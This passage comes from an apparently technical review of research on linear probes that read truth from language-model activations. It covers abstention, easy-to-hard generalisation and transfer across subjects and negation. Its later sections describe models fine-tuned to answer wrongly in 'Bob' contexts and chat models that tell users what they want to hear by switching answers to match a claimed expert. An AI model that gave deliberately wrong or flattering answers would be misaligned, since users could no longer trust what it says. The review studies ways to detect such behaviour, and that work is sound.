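Probes trained on the simplest statements did worst on the other subjects. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that the probe may overfit to the city statements because they are specialised, and that the word definitions work better because they cover more topics.

When the three-class probe could abstain, its average score on the two datasets it was not trained on rose to between 0.82 and 0.88, depending on the training set. The two-way difference-in-means probe scored between 0.21 and 0.43. This comparison favours the three-class probe, which could abstain on hard statements without penalty. When a real statement was too hard for a two-way probe, the probe's answer was counted as "neither" and marked wrong. Also, only the three-class probe was trained on invented statements.

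For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary support vector machine on the last token with the same three classes and did not let it abstain. On new statements from the dataset it was trained on, it averaged about 0.97 for cities, 0.82 for medicines and 0.89 for words. This was slightly better than sAwMIL without abstention, but on the other datasets it was slightly worse. Most of the improvement over two-way probes therefore seems to come from training on labelled examples of a third class. sAwMIL's extra stages matter when a probe has to find the relevant token itself. When the simpler probe had to read every token, its average on the other datasets fell to between 0.24 and 0.40.

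Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether the directions affect what a model writes. They cut a statement off before its ending, as in "The city of Riga is in", shifted the last activation along a probe's direction, and measured how the probability of the correct ending changed compared with a random ending of the same length. The standardised effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL's truth detector and 0.16 for the difference-in-means probe. The probe by Bürger and colleagues, trained only on true and false statements, reached 0.41, so a third class isn't needed to find a direction that affects the model's output.

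### Missing knowledge or strange names?

A probe could recognise invented statements by their unfamiliar names, without detecting whether the model has the relevant knowledge. Good results on a new dataset don't rule this out, because the researchers used the same letter-pattern method to invent names in all three datasets. They acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation as a stand-in for what models don't know, and suggest testing real facts from after a model's training data ends.

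Their own results contain some evidence on whether the "neither" detector responds to missing knowledge. The medical dataset includes obscure but real drugs, and models with 3 billion parameters are unlikely to know what all of them treat. When asked directly, the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B rejected 65% of the true medical statements, although part of that may be a habit of answering "false". If the detector responded to missing knowledge, it should have classified a fair number of real medical statements as "neither" in the smaller models. But the three-class probe did not classify more than 2% of the true or false medical statements as "neither" in any of the 16 models. For the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B, it classified 12% of the true ones as false and abstained on 21%.

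The training labels may explain this. Every real drug statement was labelled "true" or "false", whether or not the model knew the drug, so the "neither" detector learned to reject statements about real drugs. In effect, the method still assumes that human labels match what the model knows, which its inventors criticise in other probes. Researchers could avoid this by questioning each model first and labelling the real facts it doesn't know as "neither".

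### Relabelling "neither" statements as true

Fictional places are a useful comparison because their names are familiar to a model. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which is true only within a cartoon. They labeled these "neither" as well, because they were studying truth in the real world.

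They tested how much the classification of real facts depends on how the "neither" statements are labelled. They first trained the sAwMIL probe with only the real truths labelled "true". Then they relabelled one group of fictional or invented statements as "true", retrained the probe, and counted how many real truths it no longer accepted. If a probe accepted 500 true statements before the change and no longer accepted 10 of them afterwards, its retraction rate would be 2%.

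Relabelling a whole group of fictional or invented statements hardly changed how the probe classified real truths. Across 21 models, the median retraction rates were below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions. These results fit the idea that fictional and invented statements occupy a different region from real truths, so the probe's boundary can move to include them without excluding the truths.

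However, the retraction rate measures only one kind of damage. Extending the label "true" to more statements might also make a probe accept falsehoods, but Dies and colleagues calculate their rates only on true statements. A probe could have a retraction rate of zero because it classified everything as true.

The models' own answers were much less stable. In a second experiment, the researchers put 100 fictional or invented statements in the prompt before asking whether a real statement was true, false or neither. These are the median shares of true statements that models had accepted without the extra text and then stopped accepting:

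| Statements placed in the prompt | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with names modelled on real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with names modelled on fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

Unfamiliar names changed the answers more than familiar fictional ones did. These results don't show that models have stable beliefs that they fail to express, because the two experiments changed different things. In the probe experiment, the model's input stayed the same and only the probe's training labels changed. The prompt experiment added 100 sentences to the input, which could change the model's activations as well as its answer. A direct comparison would apply the original probe to the real statement with those sentences in the prompt.

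Dies and colleagues also looked for patterns in the true statements that lost their status. They grouped these statements by their activations, had Claude Sonnet 4 suggest what each group had in common, and reviewed the suggestions by hand. Several patterns match kinds of statement that simple-fact datasets are supposed to exclude:

| Pattern | Example | Models showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline category | A violin is a string | 12 of 21 |
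| Competing political categories | Dededo Village is in Guam | 6 of 21 |
| Technical vocabulary | Pseudomonas is a bacterial genus | 12 of 21 |
| Rare concept | Statements about ptomaine or nard | 15 of 21 |

All of these statements came from reference databases and were labeled "true". "A violin is a string" makes sense only if "string" means a stringed instrument, and whether a place in Guam is also in the United States depends on how one classifies a US territory. Taking labels from a database therefore doesn't keep out vague or politically ambiguous statements. The analysis is exploratory. It doesn't report how often the same patterns occur among the statements that kept their status, so it can't show how much ambiguity raises the risk of losing it.

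These experiments did not target vague or disputed claims, though Dies and colleagues name disputed claims and changing facts as possible extensions. Stability would be practical to measure for those extensions because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. Researchers could retrain a probe on several different sets of simple facts and see whether its output for a claim about who composed the *Odyssey* stays the same. If the output changed with the choice of cities or drugs in the training data, they would know not to trust it.

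## Do probes trained on easy facts work on harder questions?

As Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out, probes are meant for questions whose answers people don't know, and nobody can label those reliably. On one task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), pretrained language models far outperform people, and the labels from five recruited annotators were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. Researchers therefore hope for easy-to-hard generalisation, where a probe trained on questions that people can label also works on questions that they can't.

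### The Alice and Bob experiment

Mallen and colleagues tested this on the models they had fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contains "Bob". On each set of questions, Bob makes one kind of mistake. For example, he thinks that the most populous city in a region is always its capital. The model should therefore answer "No" if asked whether Alice thinks New York City is the capital of New York State, and "Yes" if asked whether Bob does. In arithmetic, Bob adds one to the first digit of the right answer, so he accepts 21 + 34 = 65.

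The researchers used eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and 12 sets of two-way questions, and trained a separate copy of the model for each combination. Each dataset had its own measure of difficulty:

| Questions | What made a question harder |
|---|---|
| Capitals, hemispheres and populations of cities | A smaller city |
| Authors of books | Fewer reader ratings on the website Goodreads |
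| Five kinds of arithmetic | Larger numbers |
| Science questions, sentiment of reviews, whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | Worse average performance by the Pythia models, a family of small language models |

The easiest quarter of each dataset counted as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. In the main test, the probe was trained on correctly labeled easy questions about Alice and then scored hard questions about Bob. Between training and testing, the questions became harder and the model also switched to giving wrong answers.

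Logistic regression on contrast pairs was the best of the seven probing methods. The researchers ran each question through the model twice, once followed by each possible answer, and the probe took both activations as input. They used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on familiar questions as it did in its best layer, because probes in later layers sometimes predicted Bob's answer instead of the correct one.

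To summarise the results, they calculated how much of a performance gap the probe recovered:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three terms are AUROCs measured against the correct answers. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels and tested on questions about Alice, where the model answers correctly. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, so it is about as good a guide to the truth as the model's own output in Bob's contexts. On average, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the probe trained on easy questions 0.79:

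(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.26 / 0.34 ≈ 0.76

Mallen and colleagues give 75%, calculated from unrounded figures. The probe recovered 89% when it was trained and tested on questions of every difficulty.

### Results on individual datasets

The average combines very different results. The table below shows the best method on seven of the datasets. The probe's AUROC is approximate because it is calculated from the other figures.

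| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Share recovered, easy to hard | Probe's AUROC | Share recovered, all difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.99 | 92% | 0.97 | 92% |
| Hemispheres | 0.53 | 0.87 | 92% | 0.84 | 91% |
| Implication | 0.65 | 0.97 | 86% | 0.93 | 98% |
| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.68 | 80% |
| Modular addition | 0.48 | 0.60 | 73% | 0.57 | 71% |
| Subtraction | 0.37 | 0.90 | 49% | 0.63 | 94% |
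| Capitals | 0.89 | 0.93 | −103% | 0.85 | 110% |

The figure for capitals is meaningless because the floor is only 0.04 below the ceiling, which turns a small difference in AUROC into a huge percentage. The gap is that small because the models had trouble learning Bob's mistakes about capitals. The probe still ranked the capitals well. Modular addition has the opposite problem. The probe recovered 73%, but its AUROC of 0.57 is barely better than guessing, because even the ceiling was only 0.60. The share recovered measures a probe against what the model can do, so it is a poor guide to whether anyone should rely on the probe's verdicts.

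On science questions, the probe recovered 40% of the gap when trained only on easy questions, compared with 77% when trained on every difficulty. The models did not behave very differently for Alice and Bob on this dataset either, so the 40% is less certain than it looks. Restricting the training data to easy questions did the clearest harm on subtraction, where the gap was wide and the share recovered fell from 94% to 49%.

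Mallen and colleagues also tried methods that need no labels and so could, in principle, be trained directly on hard questions. One of them, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that classifies a statement and its negation oppositely. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions. The hard questions were therefore not useful for training even when no labels were needed.

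### How hard were the hard questions?

City size was a poor measure of difficulty because the fine-tuned models did not do noticeably worse on smaller cities. The 92% for hemispheres is therefore weak evidence about hard questions. The other measures predicted the models' performance only modestly. The population dataset asked whether a city has more than 30,000 people. The researchers had to drop it from the main test because the answer was "yes" for every city in the easy quarter, so the probe had no "no" examples to learn from.

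Mallen and colleagues deliberately used only hard questions with known answers, because they could not have scored a probe on questions that human experts can't answer. In their datasets, "hard" means less familiar or needing more computation. Anyone can look up a small town's hemisphere in an atlas, but disputed claims and unsolved scientific problems have no answer key. The researchers acknowledge that their models generally could not produce output that is hard for people to evaluate.

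The fine-tuning may have made the probe's task easier too. Each model was trained on correct answers to both easy and hard questions, all under Alice's name, which could have led it to represent both the same way. Developers who lack the answers to hard questions can't give a model this training. The experiment also didn't include a model that is truthful whenever people can check its answers and untruthful only when they can't, which is the case the human simulator was meant to illustrate.

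The experiment supports the narrower claim that a model can represent the correct answer while giving a wrong one, and that a probe trained only on easier questions of the same kind can often find that representation. Transfer also improved as the base models became more capable, which is encouraging for using probes on stronger models.

### From school science to college science

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used ordinary models that had no training to give wrong answers. They compared three ways of adapting a model to a task: showing it worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuning a small number of added weights, and training a linear probe on its activations. The probe scored each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, and the highest score won. To measure the value of easy training data, they used a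 ratio much like the one above:

share recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

The share of the gap recovered is the gain in accuracy on hard questions from training on easy questions, divided by the gain from training on hard ones. For example, if a model scores 50% on hard questions with no training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, then training on easy questions recovers 8 of the 10 points, or 80% of the gap.

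With Llama-2-70B, easy data usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. The questions ranged from primary-school science to college mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science. A larger jump in difficulty reduced the benefit. When the researchers used worked examples to prepare the model for college questions, 8th-grade examples (age 13 to 14) recovered 74% of the gap, and 3rd-grade examples (age 8 to 9) recovered 57%.

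Training on easy data can work better if hard questions have more labelling errors. Hase and colleagues assumed that people mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones and trained linear probes on each. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, the probes trained on easy questions did better on college questions. They also did better in most comparisons where the labelling budget was fixed and hard questions cost twice as much to label.

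Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, perhaps through the kind of truth representation that Marks and Tegmark describe. To check whether the examples were just teaching the answer format, they tried trivially simple questions in the right format and found that the difficulty of the examples still affected performance. They could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in training, in which case the easy examples may have helped the models recall memorised answers. They also warn that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, for which no amount of human effort yields reliable labels.

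Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute the optimistic conclusion. They argue that school grade and similar measures describe what is hard for people, so they estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models. Their method, borrowed from educational testing, gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, chosen to fit the results:

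P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Kordi and colleagues split each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level and tested them on the others. On their scale, a model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty should answer it correctly about 73% of the time. Fine-tuning helped most at neighbouring levels and less at distant ones, where accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning. Difficulty for models had little to do with most human measures of difficulty, including school grade.

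Their experiments are only indirect evidence about probes, because fine-tuning, unlike training a probe, changes the model and can damage abilities it already had. But their criticism of how people measure difficulty also applies to probe experiments. If school grade barely predicts how hard a question is for models, many of the "hard" questions in earlier tests may have been easy for them, and success on those questions would be weaker evidence of generalization from easy to hard. The new measure may also place an unusual number of mislabeled questions in the hardest level, because good models will appear to fail a question if its answer key is wrong.

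In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard tests are too favourable for other reasons. In many of them, truth is the most prominent difference between the examples, the training data is balanced, and every question has an answer that the model can give. Simple-fact datasets usually have all three properties by design. The researchers built datasets that each lack one of them. None of the easy-to-hard or label-free methods they tried did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

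### Rare facts and medical questions

Even recent models know less about obscure subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) ranked people, places and other entities by how many statements the database Wikidata holds about them. GPT-5.4 produced 47% of the reference facts about the top 5% of entities and 34% of those about the rest.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined questions that models answered wrongly with at least 95% confidence. For common facts, the correct answer had a median rank of 5 or 6 among the model's candidates for the next token. For rare facts, the median rank was 16 in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 42 in Mistral-7B. The lower placement of correct answers for rare facts suggests that a probe would often have less information to detect, though it doesn't prove that the activations lack the answer.

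Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) show in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that how well a probe works depends more on the type of error the model makes than on how rare the fact is. They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete sentences about 12,293 facts, then divided the wrong answers into two groups by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model gives its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they counted the error as driven by an association with the subject. An example would be "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", since Obama is strongly associated with Chicago. The other errors depended less on the subject, as when a model with no information about Brenda Johnston gives her birthplace as Portland.

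| LLaMA-3-8B | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 52% |
| Errors driven by an association | 1% | 14% |
| Other errors | 94% | 34% |

Existing detection methods, some of which read activations, separated the second kind of error from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. For errors driven by an association, the AUROCs were only 0.48 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, true or false.

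A detector like this could score very well on rare facts, because nearly all the errors there come from missing knowledge, which is easy to detect. But if a probe treats signs of recall as signs of truth, it will probably also reject true statements about subjects that weren't in the model's training data. A good score on a model's own answers to obscure questions therefore doesn't show that the probe would correctly classify an obscure claim made by somebody else.

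*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* tested probes on expert medical questions, using models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The probes were trained on questions from MedQA, a dataset based on the US medical licensing exam. Their average AUROC on new MedQA questions was 0.78, well above chance (0.50), but the researchers consider even 0.80 too low for monitoring the safety of advice to patients. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the same probes scored between 0.52 and 0.60.

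These results show that a probe trained on expert questions can still fail on other expert questions. Rewriting MedMCQA items in the style of MedQA made no difference, and the researchers suspect the failure comes from how the exam's wrong answers were written. Because the probes were trained on exam questions, the results don't measure transfer from easy facts.

The probes did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones, for all four models and all four writing styles tested. The researchers suggest that rare diseases have distinctive vocabulary, which makes right and wrong answers easier to separate. But they identified rare diseases by keyword, so they missed those that a question described without naming. A disease can also be rare among patients and still appear often in textbooks, so this result doesn't show that probes work on facts that rarely appear in the model's training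 data.

### Why a probe fails on a hard question

A probe trained on easy facts may get a hard question wrong because the model does not know the answer or because the label is wrong, both of which can happen with any statement. The model may also know the answer but represent it differently from easy facts. More training data on easy facts would not fix any of these problems.

Poulis and colleagues found the clearest example of a difference in representation. They built statements of increasing complexity from the same knowledge of where cities are, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on similar statements about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on these five-city statements. A probe trained on five-city statements scored 0.82, so the activations did contain information about whether the count was right, but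 along a different direction from the one the simpler probe had learned.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the five-city statements are also longer, and the study did not check the models' own answers. There was a similar decline in arithmetic. Probes trained on a single operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did worse on expressions with two operations and worse still on those with three. Even a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

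If a probe trained on the hard questions does much better than one trained on easy questions, the model has relevant information that the easy-question probe missed. Mallen and colleagues made a comparable measurement by training a probe on correct labels in Bob's contexts. It had an AUROC of about 0.86 on hard questions, compared with 0.79 for the best probe trained on Alice's easy ones. This gap of 0.07 is much smaller than the gap of 0.25 for the five-city statements. The probe trained in Bob's contexts could still fall short of a perfect score because the model lacks some of the knowledge, some labels are wrong, or no linear probe can read the representation.

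The medical results can be read the same way. A probe trained on MedMCQA had an AUROC of only 0.61 on MedQA, while a probe trained on MedQA reached 0.78. The models evidently held usable information about the MedQA questions that the MedMCQA probe did not detect. Missing knowledge better explains why the MedQA probe itself reached only 0.78. A more flexible, nonlinear probe raised the score by only about 0.04, and in the two larger models, asking the model whether the answer was correct worked about as well as the linear probe.

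This test can give a misleadingly good result if the second probe works out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) examined this possibility with addition problems. Its probes could often predict the first digit of the correct sum even when the model answered incorrectly. Probes could read the two numbers almost perfectly at the fifth layer but predict the sum accurately only in deeper layers. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have succeeded as soon as the numbers were available. The researchers count this as evidence that the model had computed the answer, though not as proof that it represents the answer cleanly.

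A poor result can also mislead if the second probe had too few training examples. Gekhman and colleagues checked for this in their study of hidden knowledge by doubling the training questions from 1,000 to 2,000. Performance hardly changed, so a shortage of data was not limiting it.

Wrong labels need a separate check. They lower a probe's AUROC in the same way as its accuracy. If a share w of the labels are wrong, spread at random and equally over true and false statements, a probe with an AUROC of A against the correct answers will have:

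measured AUROC = w + (1 − 2w)A

Hase and colleagues cite an estimate that experts answer at most 72% of difficult graduate-level science questions correctly. If researchers used labels of that quality, the share of wrong labels, w, would be 0.28. A perfect probe would then score 0.72, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.9 would score 0.68. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04, so it would take many more questions to tell which probe is better. If the errors follow a pattern, such as a mistake many experts make, a probe that makes the same errors could outscore a perfect one.

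Three measurements together can usually separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Model's answers to repeated neutral questions | Probe trained on similar hard questions | Fresh check of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | Wrong or inconsistent | Does poorly | Confirms the label |
| The model represents the answer differently | Mostly correct | Does well | Confirms the label |
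| The label is wrong | Consistently contradict the label | May do well or poorly, depending on whether the errors follow a pattern | Overturns the label |

The fresh check is essential when a model consistently contradicts the label, since the model may be mistaken. The probe in the third column requires a set of hard questions with mostly correct labels, so this approach works for medicine or graduate-level science but not for questions that nobody can answer yet. For those, researchers could record a probe's scores now and compare them with the answers once an experiment or proof provides them.

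## Do the probes carry over to other subjects, wordings and kinds of truth?

A statement can be as easy as a probe's training facts and still differ from them in subject, wording or kind of truth. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on number comparisons and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. In the larger models, the probes were more than 95% accurate. The two subjects have little in common, so this was early evidence that a model represents truth in a similar way across subjects.

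In LLaMA-2-13B, the axis along which the city statements vary most also separates the true ones from the false ones. When Marks and Tegmark plotted other datasets on that axis, including uncurated ones, true and false statements often separated too. The clearest exceptions were statements containing "not".

### Why "not" can reverse a probe

At layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B, true statements about cities separated from false ones, and true negated statements separated from false negated ones, but the two directions of separation were roughly at right angles. In earlier layers the directions were opposite, and in later layers they lined up. Model size had a similar effect on number comparisons. Statements with "larger than" and "smaller than" separated in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B and in the same direction in LLaMA-2-70B.

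Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may also represent something like "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China. This association correlates with truth in plain statements about cities but with falsehood in negated ones. For example, "The city of Beijing is not in China" mentions a closely associated city and country but is false.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, and the second is 3 for associated pairs and −3 for others.

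| Statement | Activation | Score after training on plain statements | Score after training on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing is in China (true) | (2, 3) | 26 | 8 |
| Beijing is in Peru (false) | (−2, −3) | −26 | −8 |
| Beijing is not in Peru (true) | (2, −3) | −10 | 8 |
| Beijing is not in China (false) | (−2, 3) | 10 | −8 |

A difference-in-means probe trained on the plain statements learns the direction (4, 6). It classifies both plain statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. With equal numbers of plain and negated statements in the training data, association cancels out and the probe learns (4, 0), which classifies all four correctly.

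The angle between the two lines of separation depends on how strongly the model represents each property. If truth has strength g and association has strength h, plain statements separate along (g, h) and negated ones along (g, −h). The cosine similarity of these directions is:

(g² − h²) / (g² + h²)

This is −1 when the model represents only association, 0 when the two are equally strong, and 1 when it represents only truth. The lines would therefore rotate as Marks and Tegmark observed if early layers represent which words belong together and later layers represent whether the statement is true.

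Bürger and colleagues built their method on a similar idea. They found two directions that together account for how plain and negated statements separate. Along the general truth direction, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity-sensitive direction, the sides swap when the statement is negated. If plain statements separate along a direction t₁ and negated ones along t₂, simple arithmetic recovers both:

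general direction = (t₁ + t₂) / 2

polarity-sensitive direction = (t₁ − t₂) / 2

In the example, t₁ is (2, 3) and t₂ is (2, −3), so the general direction is (2, 0) and the polarity-sensitive direction is (0, 3). The researchers found this two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B. Their classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), was 94% accurate on simple statements.

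Both the model and the method depend on the assumption that the general direction represents truth. A reader of Bürger's online summary asked whether it might be a combination of several features that could stop occurring together in unfamiliar text, such as text in French. Bürger replied that the team could not rule this out. The direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement, sentences ending in "!" and lies that a model wrote itself, but he agreed that it needed many more tests.

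Adding negated statements also seems to bring the direction closer to one the model uses. In Marks and Tegmark's intervention on false Spanish statements, adding negated statements about cities to the training data raised the effect of the difference-in-means direction in LLaMA-2-13B from 0.77 to 0.85.

### One direction or many?

Negation is one difference that researchers can anticipate and include in the training data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether enough variety in the training data would produce a single linear boundary that works on every task. Probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on unfamiliar data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred much better. The variety of the datasets mattered more than the number of examples. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and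 colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on plain statements could transfer to logical transformations and to question answering.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave models questions from seven datasets and trained logistic regression probes to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. The probes transferred well among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but poorly to and from biology questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

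The probes' directions followed the same pattern. The directions for two of the general-knowledge sets had a cosine similarity above 0.7, while most other pairs were below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which set most of their weights to zero, and checked which numbers in the activation each probe used. Pairs of tasks with good transfer shared more than 30% of these numbers, while most other pairs shared less than 15%.

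More varied training did not solve the problem. Probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. A more complex classifier, which sent each activation to one or more of 16 small neural networks, did not solve the problem either. But when the training data included all seven tasks, a single linear probe did nearly as well on each task as the probe specialised for it.

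These two results are compatible. Suppose a model represents correctness only in the first number of its activation on one task, and only in the second number on another. A probe with the direction (1, 1) could classify both tasks perfectly, even though they have no truth direction in common. It would fail on a third task where the model represents correctness only in the third number. Good results on every task in the training data therefore don't establish that the tasks share a truth direction. A stricter test is to leave one task out of the training data and test the probe on it, as Azizian and colleagues did.

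The failures also make probes less useful in practice. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep a probe from labelling more than 30% of a model's wrong answers as correct on an unfamiliar task. With ordinary thresholds, it labelled 34% of them as correct on average. The strictest method they tried reduced this to 9%, but it also reduced the share of correct answers labelled as correct from 52% to 24%.

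Their evidence is weaker against probes trained on simple facts. A model that gives a wrong answer may believe it or be guessing, so a probe trained on such answers could learn to detect uncertainty. Uncertainty about a birthplace may look quite different inside a model from a slip in a long calculation. In a simple-fact dataset, by contrast, someone else wrote the statement and the model very likely knows whether it is true.

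Azizian and colleagues also call any cosine similarity below 0.5 "near-orthogonal", which is a loose standard. Each activation in their main model is a list of 3,584 numbers. Two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so even a similarity of 0.4 is far larger than chance.

*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower similarities between the directions for correct answers to general science questions, biology exam questions and the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. No pair of directions, not even science and biology, had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most were between -0.17 and 0.17. However, probes can transfer almost perfectly even when their cosine similarity is near zero.

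### Five kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile the two sides. They propose that a model has some truth directions that work across all subjects, some that work for only one, and many that work for a few. A probe trained on one subject may learn a mixture of these, so its failure to transfer to other subjects doesn't prove that no general direction exists.

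They tested this with statements of five kinds:

| Kind | Labelled true | Labelled false |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France. | Berlin is the capital of France. |
| Logical | 99 < 100. | 99 < 90. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information": this is not wrong. | "I told the jury the correct information": this is wrong. |

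Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 600 true and 600 false statements of each kind except the ethical one. For the ethical statements, the researchers took 4,000 short examples from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral judgements. They presented the statements as replies from an assistant, mostly to the request "Please tell me a fact", and averaged the activations over all tokens in each reply. Their main probes used logistic regression at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

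The probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on new statements of the kind they were trained on. They also transferred well among the five kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts.

That particular result is less surprising than it looks, because the definitional and empirical sets overlap in content. The definitional set includes the chemical formula of water, and the instructions for making false empirical statements use water's composition as an example. Even so, a probe that works on definitions, logic and ethics must use something fairly general.

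The probe may be relying on the word "not". Gemini produced the false statements by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not" or "no". Negation is therefore a clue to falsehood in all four generated sets, and a probe that relied on it would transfer among them for the wrong reason. Many false statements had a changed number or name instead, so negation alone can't explain near-perfect scores. Testing the probes on true statements that contain "not", such as "Berlin is not the capital of France", would show how much they rely on negation. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that model-written data may contain misleading cues of this sort.

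Peter Pan is fictional, and Dies and colleagues labelled statements about fictional places "neither". If the general direction separates true from false statements about both Peter Pan and Paris, it may represent agreement with what the model has learned about the subject. Marks and Tegmark mention a similar possibility, that some directions represent "accurate factual recall".

### Lies that please the user

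The probes did much worse on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. To collect these, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a message from a user who claimed relevant expertise, such as being a Stanford physics professor, and favoured a particular answer.

Suppose the model originally chose A. If the user favours D and the model now answers D, the researchers count the reply as a lie. They pair it with a reply to the same question and user biography in which the user favours A and the model answers A. The model agrees with the user both times, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

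Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had AUROCs of about 0.55 on these pairs, barely better than guessing. Probes trained on sycophantic lies didn't transfer well to the five kinds either. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe, so the activations contained usable information about when the model had switched its answer.

A probe could also score near 0.5 if the expert had persuaded the model. The model would then believe D when it said D, and a probe that tracked its current belief would rightly give both replies high scores. The model switched in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when it had been less confident, which fits persuasion as well as flattery. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly, or only those it had answered confidently. This makes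 random guessing a less likely explanation, but the expert could also have persuaded the model to abandon a correct answer. Repeating the test with users who claim no expertise would help to separate persuasion from flattery.

Further training may also change how models represent these replies. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, which have learned only to predict text, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this difference might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The Qwen models they tested showed a similar change only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more strongly, so the size of the effect depends partly on how the probe is fitted.

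The probes also failed on a dataset in which the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies in this dataset, because the user expects false ones. A probe that tracked factual truth perfectly would score 0 on these labels, and one that tracked the user's expectations would score 1. The probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored near 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it had learned something related to factual truth, but with the labels reversed.

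### Measuring similarity on the test data

Ordinary cosine similarity predicted these results poorly, because it was near zero for most pairs of probes, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues' explanation is that a probe's weights along directions in which activations barely vary affect its cosine similarity to other probes but have almost no effect on its scores. Each activation in their main model has 8,192 numbers, but nearly all the variation in the data lies along fewer than 200 directions.

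They used Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead, which weights each direction by how much the test data varies along it. For two probes with weights w₁ and w₂, it is:

(w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / √((w₁ᵀ Σ w₁)(w₂ᵀ Σ w₂))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, a table of how much each number in the activation varies and how much each pair of numbers varies together. If Σ were the identity matrix, the formula would give ordinary cosine similarity.

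Take two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 25) / 26 = −0.92, so they look like near opposites. Now suppose that in the test data the first number has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The Mahalanobis similarity is:

(100 − 0.25) / (100 + 0.25) ≈ 0.995

The second number barely changes from one statement to the next, so the two probes rank the statements in almost the same order.

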